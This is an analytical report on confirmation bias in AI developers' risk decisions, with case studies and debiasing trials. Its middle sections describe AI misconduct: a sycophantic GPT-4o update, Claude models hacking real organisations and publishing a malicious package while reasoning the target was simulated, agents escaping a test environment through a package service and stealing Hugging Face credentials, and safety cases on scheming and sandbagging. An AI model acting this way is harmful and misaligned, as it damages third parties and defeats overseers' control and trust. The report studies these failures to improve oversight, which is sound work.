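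In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, on their own and with advice from an AI system. Some of the advice was wrong in the same way as the pathologist's own estimate. The pathologists tended to stay closer to the advice in those cases, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias because the advice falsely supported a mistaken opinion. They expected time pressure to strengthen this tendency, but it appeared to weaken it.

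It makes sense to become more confident when a second opinion agrees with yours, if that opinion is independent. The pathologists could not have known that the agreement was arranged. In evaluations of AI models, the two opinions are often not independent. If an evaluator writes the instructions for an automated grader, the grader will tend to look for the kinds of failure she thought of and miss others. Its agreement with her is therefore much weaker evidence than a colleague's would be. The experiment had only 28 participants and tested one type of estimate, so it gives little indication of how large the effect would be elsewhere, but it suggests that professional training does not remove the effect.

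### When people who disagree about AI risk talk it through

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the concerned participants, all specialists in the subject, and 0.12% among the sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The two sides exchanged arguments at length and looked for questions, due to resolve by 2030, whose answers would change their minds most. Neither side moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

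The gap alone doesn't show that either side was protecting its beliefs. Suppose both sides saw strong evidence of danger, ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and applied that likelihood ratio exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The concerned side would go from 20% to 71% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.2%, so the gap would grow from 20 points to 70 although nobody had made an error. With equally strong evidence against a catastrophe, the concerned side would fall to 2.4% and the sceptics to 0.012%, and the gap would shrink to about 2 points. How far two groups converge in percentage points depends heavily on where they start and on whether the evidence is for or against a catastrophe.

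The participants might also have learned little that was new to them. Most of the arguments were already in print, and people who have thought about a subject for years have usually taken the best-known objections into account. If these participants had done so, they were right not to change their views. But they may equally have dismissed those objections unfairly years earlier, which a later experiment would not detect. The institute also chose people because they disagreed, so the study doesn't show how stubborn experts are in general.

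The same method allows a better test. Before the answer to a question is known, participants state what they would believe given either answer. One of the questions was whether a reputable evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If a participant said such a finding would raise her estimate to 5%, but then found reasons to stay at 0.1%, she would need to explain the discrepancy. A developer could have each member of a release committee write down, before a test, how each possible result would change their estimate.

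### Who took part

Most participants in these experiments were students, schoolchildren or members of survey panels. Snyder and Swann tested only women, because more women were available, and Wason's 29 students all studied psychology. The professionals were managers, Dutch civil servants, pathologists and forecasters. None of the experiments tested an AI developer's staff on a decision about that developer's own system.

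Such staff differ from the participants in ways that could make the bias stronger or weaker. Engineers regularly compare fractions at work and would very likely score above 52% on the parking table. In Hemesath and Tepe's studies, better-educated people were more likely to give the correct answer. But the researchers found no substantial difference between education groups in how much attitudes swayed them, though they warn that their samples were too small to test this well. Being good with numbers may therefore reduce mistakes overall without making the remaining ones less likely to favour people's existing views.

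Developers' staff also have colleagues who can check their work, and they have weeks to do it, while the participants had minutes. But their careers, friendships and often a good deal of money depend on the answer, whereas the students who failed to turn over the 7 had nothing at stake. Those students' failure suggests that removing financial interests would not be enough to make people test their beliefs well. It is harder to say how much worse people test when they have a stake, because none of these experiments varied what participants stood to gain from a particular answer about an AI system.

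A direct experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give evaluators at several companies the same test results, tell half that the results came from their own company's model and half that they came from a competitor's, and compare the two groups' verdicts.

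## Recorded risk decisions at AI developers and operators

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest evidence about developers' own staff comes from the accounts that companies and their investigators publish after something has gone wrong. These accounts describe real decisions by people who had careers and money at stake. But nobody varied the conditions to see what would change, and whoever wrote each account already knew the outcome.

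### How to recognise bias in a past decision

Anyone who blames confirmation bias for a decision should be able to answer four questions:

- What did the decision-makers believe beforehand?
- What evidence against that belief was available at the time?
- Did they look for this evidence, and if they had it, did they discount it?
- Would incentives, haste, ignorance or concealment explain the decision just as well?

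People who never had the evidence can't have discounted it, although they may have failed to look for it. People who conceal a fact usually believe it, so their judgement may be sound even if they acted badly. A team in a hurry skips checks of every kind, whereas a biased team skips the ones that could prove it wrong. Incentives are the hardest to separate from bias. An executive might launch a product she knows is risky because it will make money, or she might come to believe it is safe because it will make money. Only the second is motivated reasoning, and outsiders can rarely tell which happened without her private messages.

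Hindsight makes recorded risk decisions harder to judge. Once a model has misbehaved, a tester's vague remark looks like a warning, and readers forget the other vague remarks that weren't followed by trouble. Inquiries into older disasters, such as the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, have the same problem.

### Good metrics and uneasy testers

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. However, some of the expert testers who talk with each model before a launch said that it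 "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back based only on those remarks, but launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI believed the update was an improvement, and each change in it had looked beneficial on its own. The evidence against this was the testers' unease, which the company openly weighed and overrode. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but they had no launch test for it and had not made it an explicit part of the hands-on testing.

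The user trial was poor evidence about whether the model had learned to flatter people. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and the trial's measures included the same kind of ratings. A flattering model would do well in such a trial, and so would a more helpful one. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and the result may even have been evidence of flattery, but OpenAI treated it as a reason to launch.

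The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the user trial overrule the testers. It's less clear that bias caused the mistake. The testers' remarks deserved little weight if testers often say such things about updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI doesn't report how often they do. A general habit of trusting numbers over impressions would also have led to the launch, even if nobody favoured a particular answer. Distinguishing bias from this habit would require a case in which the numbers were bad and the testers were enthusiastic. If OpenAI had sided with the testers in that case, the habit could not explain both decisions.

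Ignorance explains much of this decision, since a company that doesn't measure sycophancy is likely to miss it. The company also had an incentive to launch, because it wanted users to like its product. The account is consistent with confirmation bias in how people interpreted the trial, but the decision can be explained without it.

### A true belief and a missing fact

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the robotaxi company Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Some early media reports wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision, and Cruise staff defended their correct belief that the Nissan had caused it. Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit and accused it of failing to disclose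 the dragging.

Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California utilities regulator, uses internal messages to reconstruct the night of the collision. At 1:06 a.m. the chief executive sent two colleagues a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. The head of government affairs wanted to show regulators this clip first, to "establish clear fault of human driver", and then the wider scene. Another executive asked for a version that ended once the pedestrian had landed in front of the Cruise car. Quinn Emanuel concluded that regulators probably saw neither clip.

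None of the Cruise employees the firm interviewed said they had understood that night that the car had dragged the pedestrian. But a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, and his pictures were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m. The full 45-second video became available at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not alert anyone until 6:28. By morning the company's leaders knew about the dragging and had discussed it. They decided to play the full video to officials and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning what the car had done after the impact. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise also did not correct its statement to the press.

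Quinn Emanuel attributed this partly to a "myopic focus" on correcting the story that the Cruise car had caused the accident. The dragging concerned what the Cruise car did next, and did not contradict the belief that the Nissan driver was at fault. People focused on proving one point may not notice that someone else needs a different question answered, which Seth Herd would count as a bias in framing.

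That is an inference, however, and part of the story doesn't fit it. The executives who edited clips were choosing what to show others, as Nickerson's attorney does knowingly. Once they knew about the dragging, they had no mistaken belief about the accident left to protect. Any mistaken belief they still held was about the officials, whom they expected to notice the dragging on the video and ask about it.

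Concealment would also explain the silence. The firm found that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead. Some evidence supports that finding: the national road safety regulator received the full video within hours of its meeting, and employees said they had discussed the dragging fully with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments. But the firm worked for Cruise and General Motors, did not interview any regulators, and could not determine from its forensic review which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. When Cruise published the findings, it accepted them and announced that nine people had left over its response. The chief executive and two other senior leaders had also left since the accident.

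The investigation also did not examine whether Cruise judged its cars safe enough to stay on the road, which is the question closest to an AI risk decision. Quinn Emanuel considered that a matter for engineers. The engineering analysis that Cruise commissioned found that the car mistook the collision for a side impact and so pulled over when it should have stopped, but the analysis did not cover anyone's reasoning.

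### A test environment that nobody checked

Anthropic tests the hacking ability of its Claude models with exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that some of these exercises were connected to the real internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, although the instructions said that the model had no internet access. Models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

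The companies believed the environment was sealed, and Anthropic writes that neither knew otherwise. Transcripts and network logs had contained evidence against this belief since April, when the earliest incidents occurred, but nobody examined them closely enough. Anthropic began a review of 141,006 runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own breach, and found all three incidents by the next day.

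The evidence was quick to find once someone looked for it, but a routine spot check would probably have missed it. Only six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, so someone who read a thousand transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. Checking the environment directly would have been far better. A tester can try to reach an outside website from inside the environment in minutes, and success proves that it isn't sealed. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access before the tests began among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

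People seldom test what they are sure of, which could be confirmation bias in the search for evidence. But a check can also be missed because two companies each assume the other has done it. The simplest explanation is that no one knew about the internet access, and nothing in the account shows that anyone saw a sign of it and explained it away.

One model's reasoning contained something like confirmation bias. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a real public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early in the run, the model's written reasoning included the point that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. The reasoning then settled on the view that everything was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. When automated scanners installed the package, the reasoning described them as part of the exercise. Whether or not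 "bias" is the right word for a language model's output, staff evidently cannot rely on the model under test to notice that the environment is real.

Developers also have to interpret incidents afterwards, and they have an interest in what they conclude. Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend). The misconfiguration is a good reason for that view, but in all four runs of the most serious incident, the model's reasoning eventually identified the target as real and the attack continued. Anthropic also lists its "proactive review" as a difference from OpenAI's case, though the review began in response to OpenAI's disclosure. It does warn against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a follow-up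 dated 31 August, adds an incident that a misconfiguration can't explain. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI breach that prompted Anthropic's review involved AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In July 2026, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them solve the test. They escaped through Artifactory, a service meant to supply them with software packages, which they had also turned into a message board. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, which lets readers compare what staff saw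 with what they did.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The message board remained in use in June |
| 27 June | An alert, which they traced to agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
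| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Took it offline, then rebuilt it and blocked the known route |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service in operation | Resumed hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement that it had suffered a breach | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |

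Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early entries as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The decision of 27 June is the most revealing, because the responders had the important facts. OpenAI records their advice but not their reasons, so one can only guess what they believed. They may have thought that a hacking test would produce behaviour that looks like hacking. That would be a sensible reading of the original alert, which was about agents probing machines for open ports, since agents might do that whether or not they were securely contained. It would be less sensible once agents were found to be moving through the network using the package service, because that is much more likely if containment is failing. If the responders dismissed both findings for the same reason, they interpreted the evidence to fit what they already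 expected.

Poor communication is at least as good an explanation. An internal team had seen the message board in May and responders had seen it in June, but OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' communication. In a hypothetical case, three groups each start with a 5% estimate that containment is failing, and each sees one sign that is three times as likely if containment is failing as if it is holding. Each group should raise its estimate to about 14%, and might reasonably carry on. Someone who knew of all three signs, and could treat them as independent, should estimate 59%. An organisation can therefore underreact badly even if everyone in it correctly interprets the evidence they have.

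The decision to resume testing on 7 July raises a different problem. Staff had blocked the flaw that agents had used to take control of Artifactory. Early the next day, agents reached the internet again, and by 9 July they were doing so on a large scale by exploiting other weaknesses in the service. Staff seem to have assumed that one particular route was open, when the better hypothesis was that the agents would search for any route. As in the number-rule task, the first guess was too narrow, and checking that the blocked route stayed blocked would not test the wider hypothesis. Ignorance is part of the explanation, because nobody at OpenAI knew of the other flaws, and haste may be too, because two days is not long for such a check. But staff did know by then that the agents had found and used one serious flaw on their own.

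The question OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 17 July suggests that staff saw their company as a possible victim of the breach rather than its source, which was a natural assumption for a customer. OpenAI writes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It has not finished reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents, and the August report concentrates on technical lessons, so the reasons behind the June advice may still become public.

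### Decisions to stop

Developers also act on evidence they don't like. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. Axios reported that by late August OpenAI had delayed the release of its next model, Astra. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

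OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that developers do not always explain away bad results. A company that plans a release presumably expects the model to be ready, and a launch usually brings in money. OpenAI still gave up the launch after its own tests produced unwelcome results.

However, the incentives had changed since the spring. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and another incident might have harmed the company more than a delay would. Wanting to avoid that could make staff cautious, just as wanting revenue could make them optimistic. In July, staff had also seen what agents that exceeded their limits could do. In June, such agents had not seemed a reason to interrupt a test, but in September the company withheld a model with the same tendency. The decisions differ in kind, since one concerned an internal test and the other a public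 launch. But even if they had been identical, staff would have been right to start from a higher estimate of the danger after July. The September decision therefore shows that a developer can act on unwelcome results after a serious incident, but it is little evidence of what the same people would have done before one.

### Outsiders review a safety case

Developers' written safety arguments are a different kind of evidence, because outsiders can check the reasoning without reconstructing who knew what. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe how six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months examining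 it, or about four person-months in total. Barrett and colleagues give confirmation bias and conflicting incentives as reasons for external review.

DeepMind's argument rests on two claims. The first is that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most capable humans and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and its setting. DeepMind based this claim on published work and its own analysis of threats. The second claim is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, and the evidence for it is the model's performance on test tasks. If both claims are true, the model can't cause severe harm through misalignment. The test results matter only if the first claim is true, so someone who is 70% sure of that claim can't get more than 70% confidence from the argument, however badly the model does on the tests.

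The reviewers therefore looked for cases of severe harm without exceptional stealth. They found two:

- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone.
- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

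In both companies, someone had access to a powerful system and the ordinary controls failed, although nobody was hiding anything. These examples count against DeepMind's premise that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had labelled the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

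The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest. DeepMind's safety case had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion for financial losses, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. The CrowdStrike incident easily exceeds the threshold, and one counter-example is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. DeepMind could reply that both incidents were accidents, while its argument is about scheming. But if an honest mistake can get past ordinary controls and do that much damage, deliberate sabotage that looks like an honest mistake might do the same without much stealth.

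The reviewers weighed the test results using likelihood ratios but did not assign numbers, because they considered the inputs too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly support the claim that matters, that it lacks them in actual use. One reason was that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

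Some of the gaps may exist only in what DeepMind published. The reviewers had a clarification of the main claim before they started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had no description of the whole system, no underlying hazard analysis and no details of who would use the model. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on a release or whether it was exploratory research, in which case no risk decision depended on it.

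Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the leanings of DeepMind's authors. Reviewers with that aim would find faults in almost any safety case, even an impartial one, so a list of faults is weak evidence that the authors were biased. Faults that all favoured the same conclusion would be better evidence. The thin support for the premise about human oversight fits that pattern, since it made the model look safer. But people protecting a belief don't usually publish objections to it, and DeepMind's authors had published several objections to their own argument, which the reviewers praised.

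### Reviewers with more access

METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had much better conditions for its reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the first of these reviews from Anthropic's side. The company had argued in about 60 pages that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 was very low. METR read an extended, unredacted version and could request information from many parts of the company. A separate team inside Anthropic had the same information as the report's writers and produced its own critique. Both METR and the internal team disputed some of the details or the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

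More access may lead to more agreement, because it lets reviewers resolve doubts that an outsider can't, but the two reviews differ in too many ways to show this. They concerned different models and different arguments. Barrett and colleagues were trying to break the case, while METR was checking facts and forming its own view. Anthropic also claimed only that the risk was very low, and chose the term "risk report" because it didn't think its methods were rigorous enough for a safety case. We don't know how often METR would agree with a report that was wrong, so we can't estimate a likelihood ratio for its agreement.

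The review's timing also limited how much it could inform the original decision. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and published the report in the autumn, after about six months of work. Its writers were assessing a model that customers had been using for months. To conclude that the risk was high, they would have had to say that their employer had made a serious mistake. Nickerson found that people become more biased once they have taken a position, which suggests that this is a bad time to ask for a fair assessment.

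Even so, the writers did change their minds about the basic structure of their argument. Anthropic had planned to make three largely separate arguments: that the model wasn't capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it had no intention of committing it, and that the company would stop it if it tried. Bowman says this plan didn't quite work, because unmonitored models could already do a fair amount of harm and no leading developer had everything in place to make the argument from control compelling. The writers instead made a separate argument for each of nine routes to catastrophe. In the process they found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the routes. Someone who only wanted to defend the release would have had little reason to look for it.

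### Why these cases can't show how common the bias is

In each of these cases, people held a belief, had an interest in it or at least a habit of relying on it, and had evidence against it within reach, so confirmation bias could have affected the decision. Estimating how often it does would also require data on decisions that never became public. Teams leave no incident report when they misread a weak test but the model they release is harmless, or when they read the test correctly and quietly fix the model.

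Suppose a developer prepares 100 launches. Testers are uneasy about 20 of them, and the company goes ahead with 18 of the 20. Two of those 18 turn out badly, as does one of the 80 launches that worried nobody. The public hears about the three failures and learns that the company overrode its testers before two of them. That looks damning, but the other 16 overruled warnings were not followed by a failure. The testers' unease was still informative, since about 11% of the launches that worried them failed, compared with about 1% of the others. Whether the company should have acted on it depends on how much harm a failure could do. An 11% risk may be acceptable for an update that the company can withdraw within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but unacceptable for a test that could end in a break-in at another company.

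The published accounts cover only failures. Except for the DeepMind review, they come from the companies themselves, investigators the companies hired, or reporters working from company documents. The figures needed to judge how typical these failures are, such as how often testers object and how often they prove right, are in the developers' own files.

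## Controlled trials of debiasing training

Researchers can evaluate debiasing training by giving it to one group of people, giving another group a different course or none, and then testing both. They cannot rerun a release decision to see whether trained staff would have decided differently. Early trials found little improvement. Later trials found more, but only some of them tested for confirmation bias, and most of their participants were students or paid volunteers.

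### What the training contains

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) built their training from four elements that Baruch Fischhoff had proposed in 1982: a warning that the bias exists, an explanation of which way it pushes judgement, feedback on a person's own answers, and extended coaching with strategies for avoiding the bias. For example, a trainer might warn an AI evaluator that people look for support for their guesses, and explain that she will therefore tend to trust a clean result she expected. The trainer might then show her that nine of the twelve tests she chose could only have supported her guess, and coach her as she practises designing better ones.

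IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the work. In 2005 a presidential commission had found that analysts assessing Iraq's weapons programmes accepted information that fitted the prevailing theory and rejected information that contradicted it.

The video game mentioned earlier, the detective story *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, uses all four elements. Players search for a missing neighbour and clear her of a crime, which takes about an hour over three levels. They make decisions on limited evidence, such as how to test a suspicion, and these decisions reveal how biased they are. After each level, experts explain three biases with examples: confirmation bias, bias blind spot, and the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character when their situation would explain it. Players rate how biased they think they were and then see their actual scores.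 Next, they work through practice problems on confirmation bias, five over the whole game, and find out immediately whether each answer was right. They also learn rules for testing a hypothesis, such as changing only the suspected cause.

Morewedge and colleagues compared the game with a 30-minute video, *Unbiasing Your Biases*. A narrator defines the same three biases, actors demonstrate them in short scenes, and the narrator suggests ways to avoid them. Viewers get no practice or feedback.

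### How to read an effect size

Researchers usually report the result of such a trial as an effect size, d or g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Suppose untrained people average 10 biased answers to 20 questions, with a standard deviation of 4. If trained people average 8, the effect size is (10 − 8) / 4 = 0.5.

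The effect size d is easier to understand when converted to the chance that a randomly chosen trained person is less biased than a randomly chosen untrained one. That chance is 50% if training has no effect. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, it is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

| Effect size | How often the trained person does better |
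|---|---|
| 0.26 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 71% |
| 1.0 | 76% |
| 2.0 | 92% |

Some researchers test the same people before and after training and divide the average improvement by the standard deviation of the improvements. This often gives a larger effect size, because people may differ a lot in how biased they are but improve by similar amounts. If the people in the example had gone from 10 biased answers to 8, and their improvements had a standard deviation of 2.5, the effect size would be 0.8 instead of 0.5. The percentages in the table don't apply to effect sizes calculated this way.

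### A detective game against a video

In Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh took a bias test, were randomly assigned to the game (160 people) or the video (83), and took a second test immediately afterwards. Eight weeks later, 196 of them took a third test online. Each test used different questions. The table shows before-after effect sizes for confirmation bias.

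| | Straight after training | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Game | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Game, only the kinds of problem it taught | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Game, only the kinds it did not teach | 0.79 | 0.65 |

About half of the game's effect remained after two months. However, the experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from having taken a similar test before. Comparing the game with the video avoids this problem, because both groups took the same tests. After adjusting for scores on the first test, the published test statistics imply that the game's players were about 0.8 standard deviations less biased than the video's viewers straight after training, but only about 0.3 less biased after two months. At that later point, a randomly chosen player would do better than a randomly chosen viewer a little under 60% of the time.

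The last two rows of the table help show whether players had become less biased or had only learned the puzzles. The game taught three of the six kinds of problem in the tests. Morewedge and colleagues' paper and its supplement differ on which of Wason's two tasks was among the three, but Sellier and colleagues list the card task as part of the game. If so, the untaught problems were the number-rule task, choosing between detailed and sparse descriptions of people, and judging from a set of counts whether two things go together. Players improved about as much on these as on the problems they had practised, which they could not have done by memorising answers. Oddly, the improvement lasted better on the unfamiliar problems. Practice with the tests may have contributed to the improvement, but without an untrained group there is no way to tell how much.

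None of the six kinds of problem requires people to hold a view they care about, so the tests barely measure motivated reasoning. An evaluator who learns from the game how to test claims better may still not want to test the claim that her own model is safe.

The video was better at teaching people to recognise biases. On a separate quiz, where people had to identify the bias in a described incident, the average score rose from about 35 out of 100 to 69 among the viewers and 59 among the players. An employer who compared the courses using a quiz like this would have chosen the video, although its viewers went on to show more bias than the players.

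Drop-out is a smaller problem than in many studies. About a fifth of the people who finished the laboratory session did not complete the third test in time, but even if all the missing players had gone back to their original scores, the average improvement among players would be only about a fifth smaller. It's less clear which part of the game made it effective. Morewedge and colleagues suggest personal feedback and practice. The game was also twice as long as the video, but length alone is unlikely to be the explanation, because the half of players who completed only the first level had overall bias scores that did not differ significantly from those of people who played the whole game.

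A second experiment, with 238 people, used a new game and video about three other biases: anchoring (relying too heavily on the first number seen), social projection (assuming that others think as one does) and representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks). Its results show that before-after effect sizes can be misleading. Straight after training, the effect sizes were almost identical for the game (1.74) and the video (1.75), but bias scores had fallen by 32% among players and 26% among viewers, a statistically significant difference.

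### Watching someone else play

A later experiment added an untrained group. In *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020) tested 277 people in Boston for anchoring, projection and representativeness. Between two tests, the untrained group took a five-minute break. The others watched the video, played the second game, or watched live on their own screens as another participant played it.

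| Between the two tests | People | Before-after effect size, all three biases |
|---|---|---|
| Short break | 74 | 0.38 |
| Video | 73 | 1.52 |
| Watching a player | 64 | 1.86 |
| Playing | 66 | 2.00 |

The untrained group, who only took a break, improved too, presumably because they had practised on the first test. They improved on representativeness but not significantly on the other two biases, so the practice effect evidently depends on the bias. Nobody measured it for confirmation bias, so one can't simply subtract 0.38 from the first game's 1.09. At least in this experiment, practice explains only a small part of the result, since all three trained groups did far better on the second test than the untrained group.

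Watching someone play worked better than the video and nearly as well as playing. Playing had an advantage of about 0.4 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant but might have been in a larger experiment. The player's performance did not affect how much the observer learned. People who became better at recognising biases also tended to become less biased, so knowing about a bias seems to help, even if it isn't enough.

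The game and the video used different examples and definitions, which could explain why observers did better than viewers. Yoon and colleagues therefore ran two online experiments, with 896 and 494 people, on a much simpler skill. Participants guessed the weights of household objects, saw another person's guess, and could revise their own. Averaging the two guesses is usually a good rule. Some participants watched a five-minute recording of someone doing this and then used the rule more than untrained participants did, by 0.54 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.82 in the other. The recording also helped people who had already read an explanation of the rule.

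An AI developer could copy this training at low cost by having new evaluators watch a colleague work through a difficult case, including the colleague's mistakes and the feedback on them. But Yoon and colleagues did not test for confirmation bias, and they measured all outcomes on the day of the training.

### What the trials show together

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. In the 41 trials that could be pooled on whether people committed biases, training had an average effect of g = 0.26 compared with control groups (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). A trained student would therefore do better than an untrained one about 57% of the time (54% to 61% across the interval). In the 20-question test example, that is about one fewer biased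 answer.

Confirmation bias seems harder to reduce than the average bias. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post by two of the review's authors, reports that confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge through education". Students could understand the bias and still look for information that supported what they believed. The post gives no effect size, and the quotation could mean either that the average effect was close to zero or that it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

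The pessimism may apply mainly to lessons that explain the bias. According to the same post, educational games worked better than lectures, and Morewedge and colleagues' video had only a small effect on confirmation bias. Mayenson Bremnes and Betrancourt report that short lessons reduced confirmation bias among primary-school pupils in two versions of their experiment. The reductions were statistically significant but not necessarily large, and children may differ from engineers in how firmly they hold their beliefs.

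Overconfidence was easier to reduce. In *Change my mind* (2025), a University of Queensland press release, Swaryandini explains that people remember the occasions when they were right, and that proper feedback on their judgements can correct this. Feedback on confirmation bias is harder to give, because someone who never looked for contrary evidence doesn't find out what it would have shown. This is a particular difficulty for AI evaluators, because if they clear a model and nothing goes wrong, they may have judged it correctly or just been lucky. Useful practice would require cases with known answers, such as models in which a colleague has hidden a dangerous ability.

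The trials' quality is a serious weakness. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran or reported it that could distort its result. An "unclear" rating may only mean that a paper left out details, so it doesn't show that the result is wrong. Still, the review has no clearly sound trials to check the average against. They also found some risk of publication bias, which occurs when successful trials are published more often than unsuccessful ones. Publication bias usually inflates an average, so the true effect may be below 0.26.

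### A semester of practice

Bishop, Feltz and Conway, in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, report much larger effects from a university course. They compared 113 students in two critical thinking classes with 284 in other introductory philosophy classes. The course covered five rules:

- Don't infer that one thing caused another merely because they occurred together.
- Expect an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one.
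- Ignore costs that you can no longer recover.
- Compare an option with the best alternative.
- Don't expect chance events to even out (the gambler's fallacy).

The teacher introduced each rule with a case that nearly everyone gets right. For the rule about causes, this might be someone who eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. The students agreed to the rule and learned a rhyme for it. For the rest of the semester they met harder cases, mixed together so they had to notice which rule applied. When a student missed one, the teacher reminded her of the easy case and the rule she had agreed to. Bishop and colleagues think that people often already know a good rule but fail to notice when to use it.

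Bishop and colleagues showed the students one weak argument per rule and asked how much reason the argument gave them to accept its conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). By the end of the semester, the effects on four of the rules ranged from 0.91 to 2.01. Sixteen months later, 94 students answered new questions. The table gives their average ratings at the start of the course, at its end and 16 months later. Lower ratings are better because the arguments were weak.

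| Rule | Trained (28 students) | Untrained (66 students) | Difference at 16 months, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
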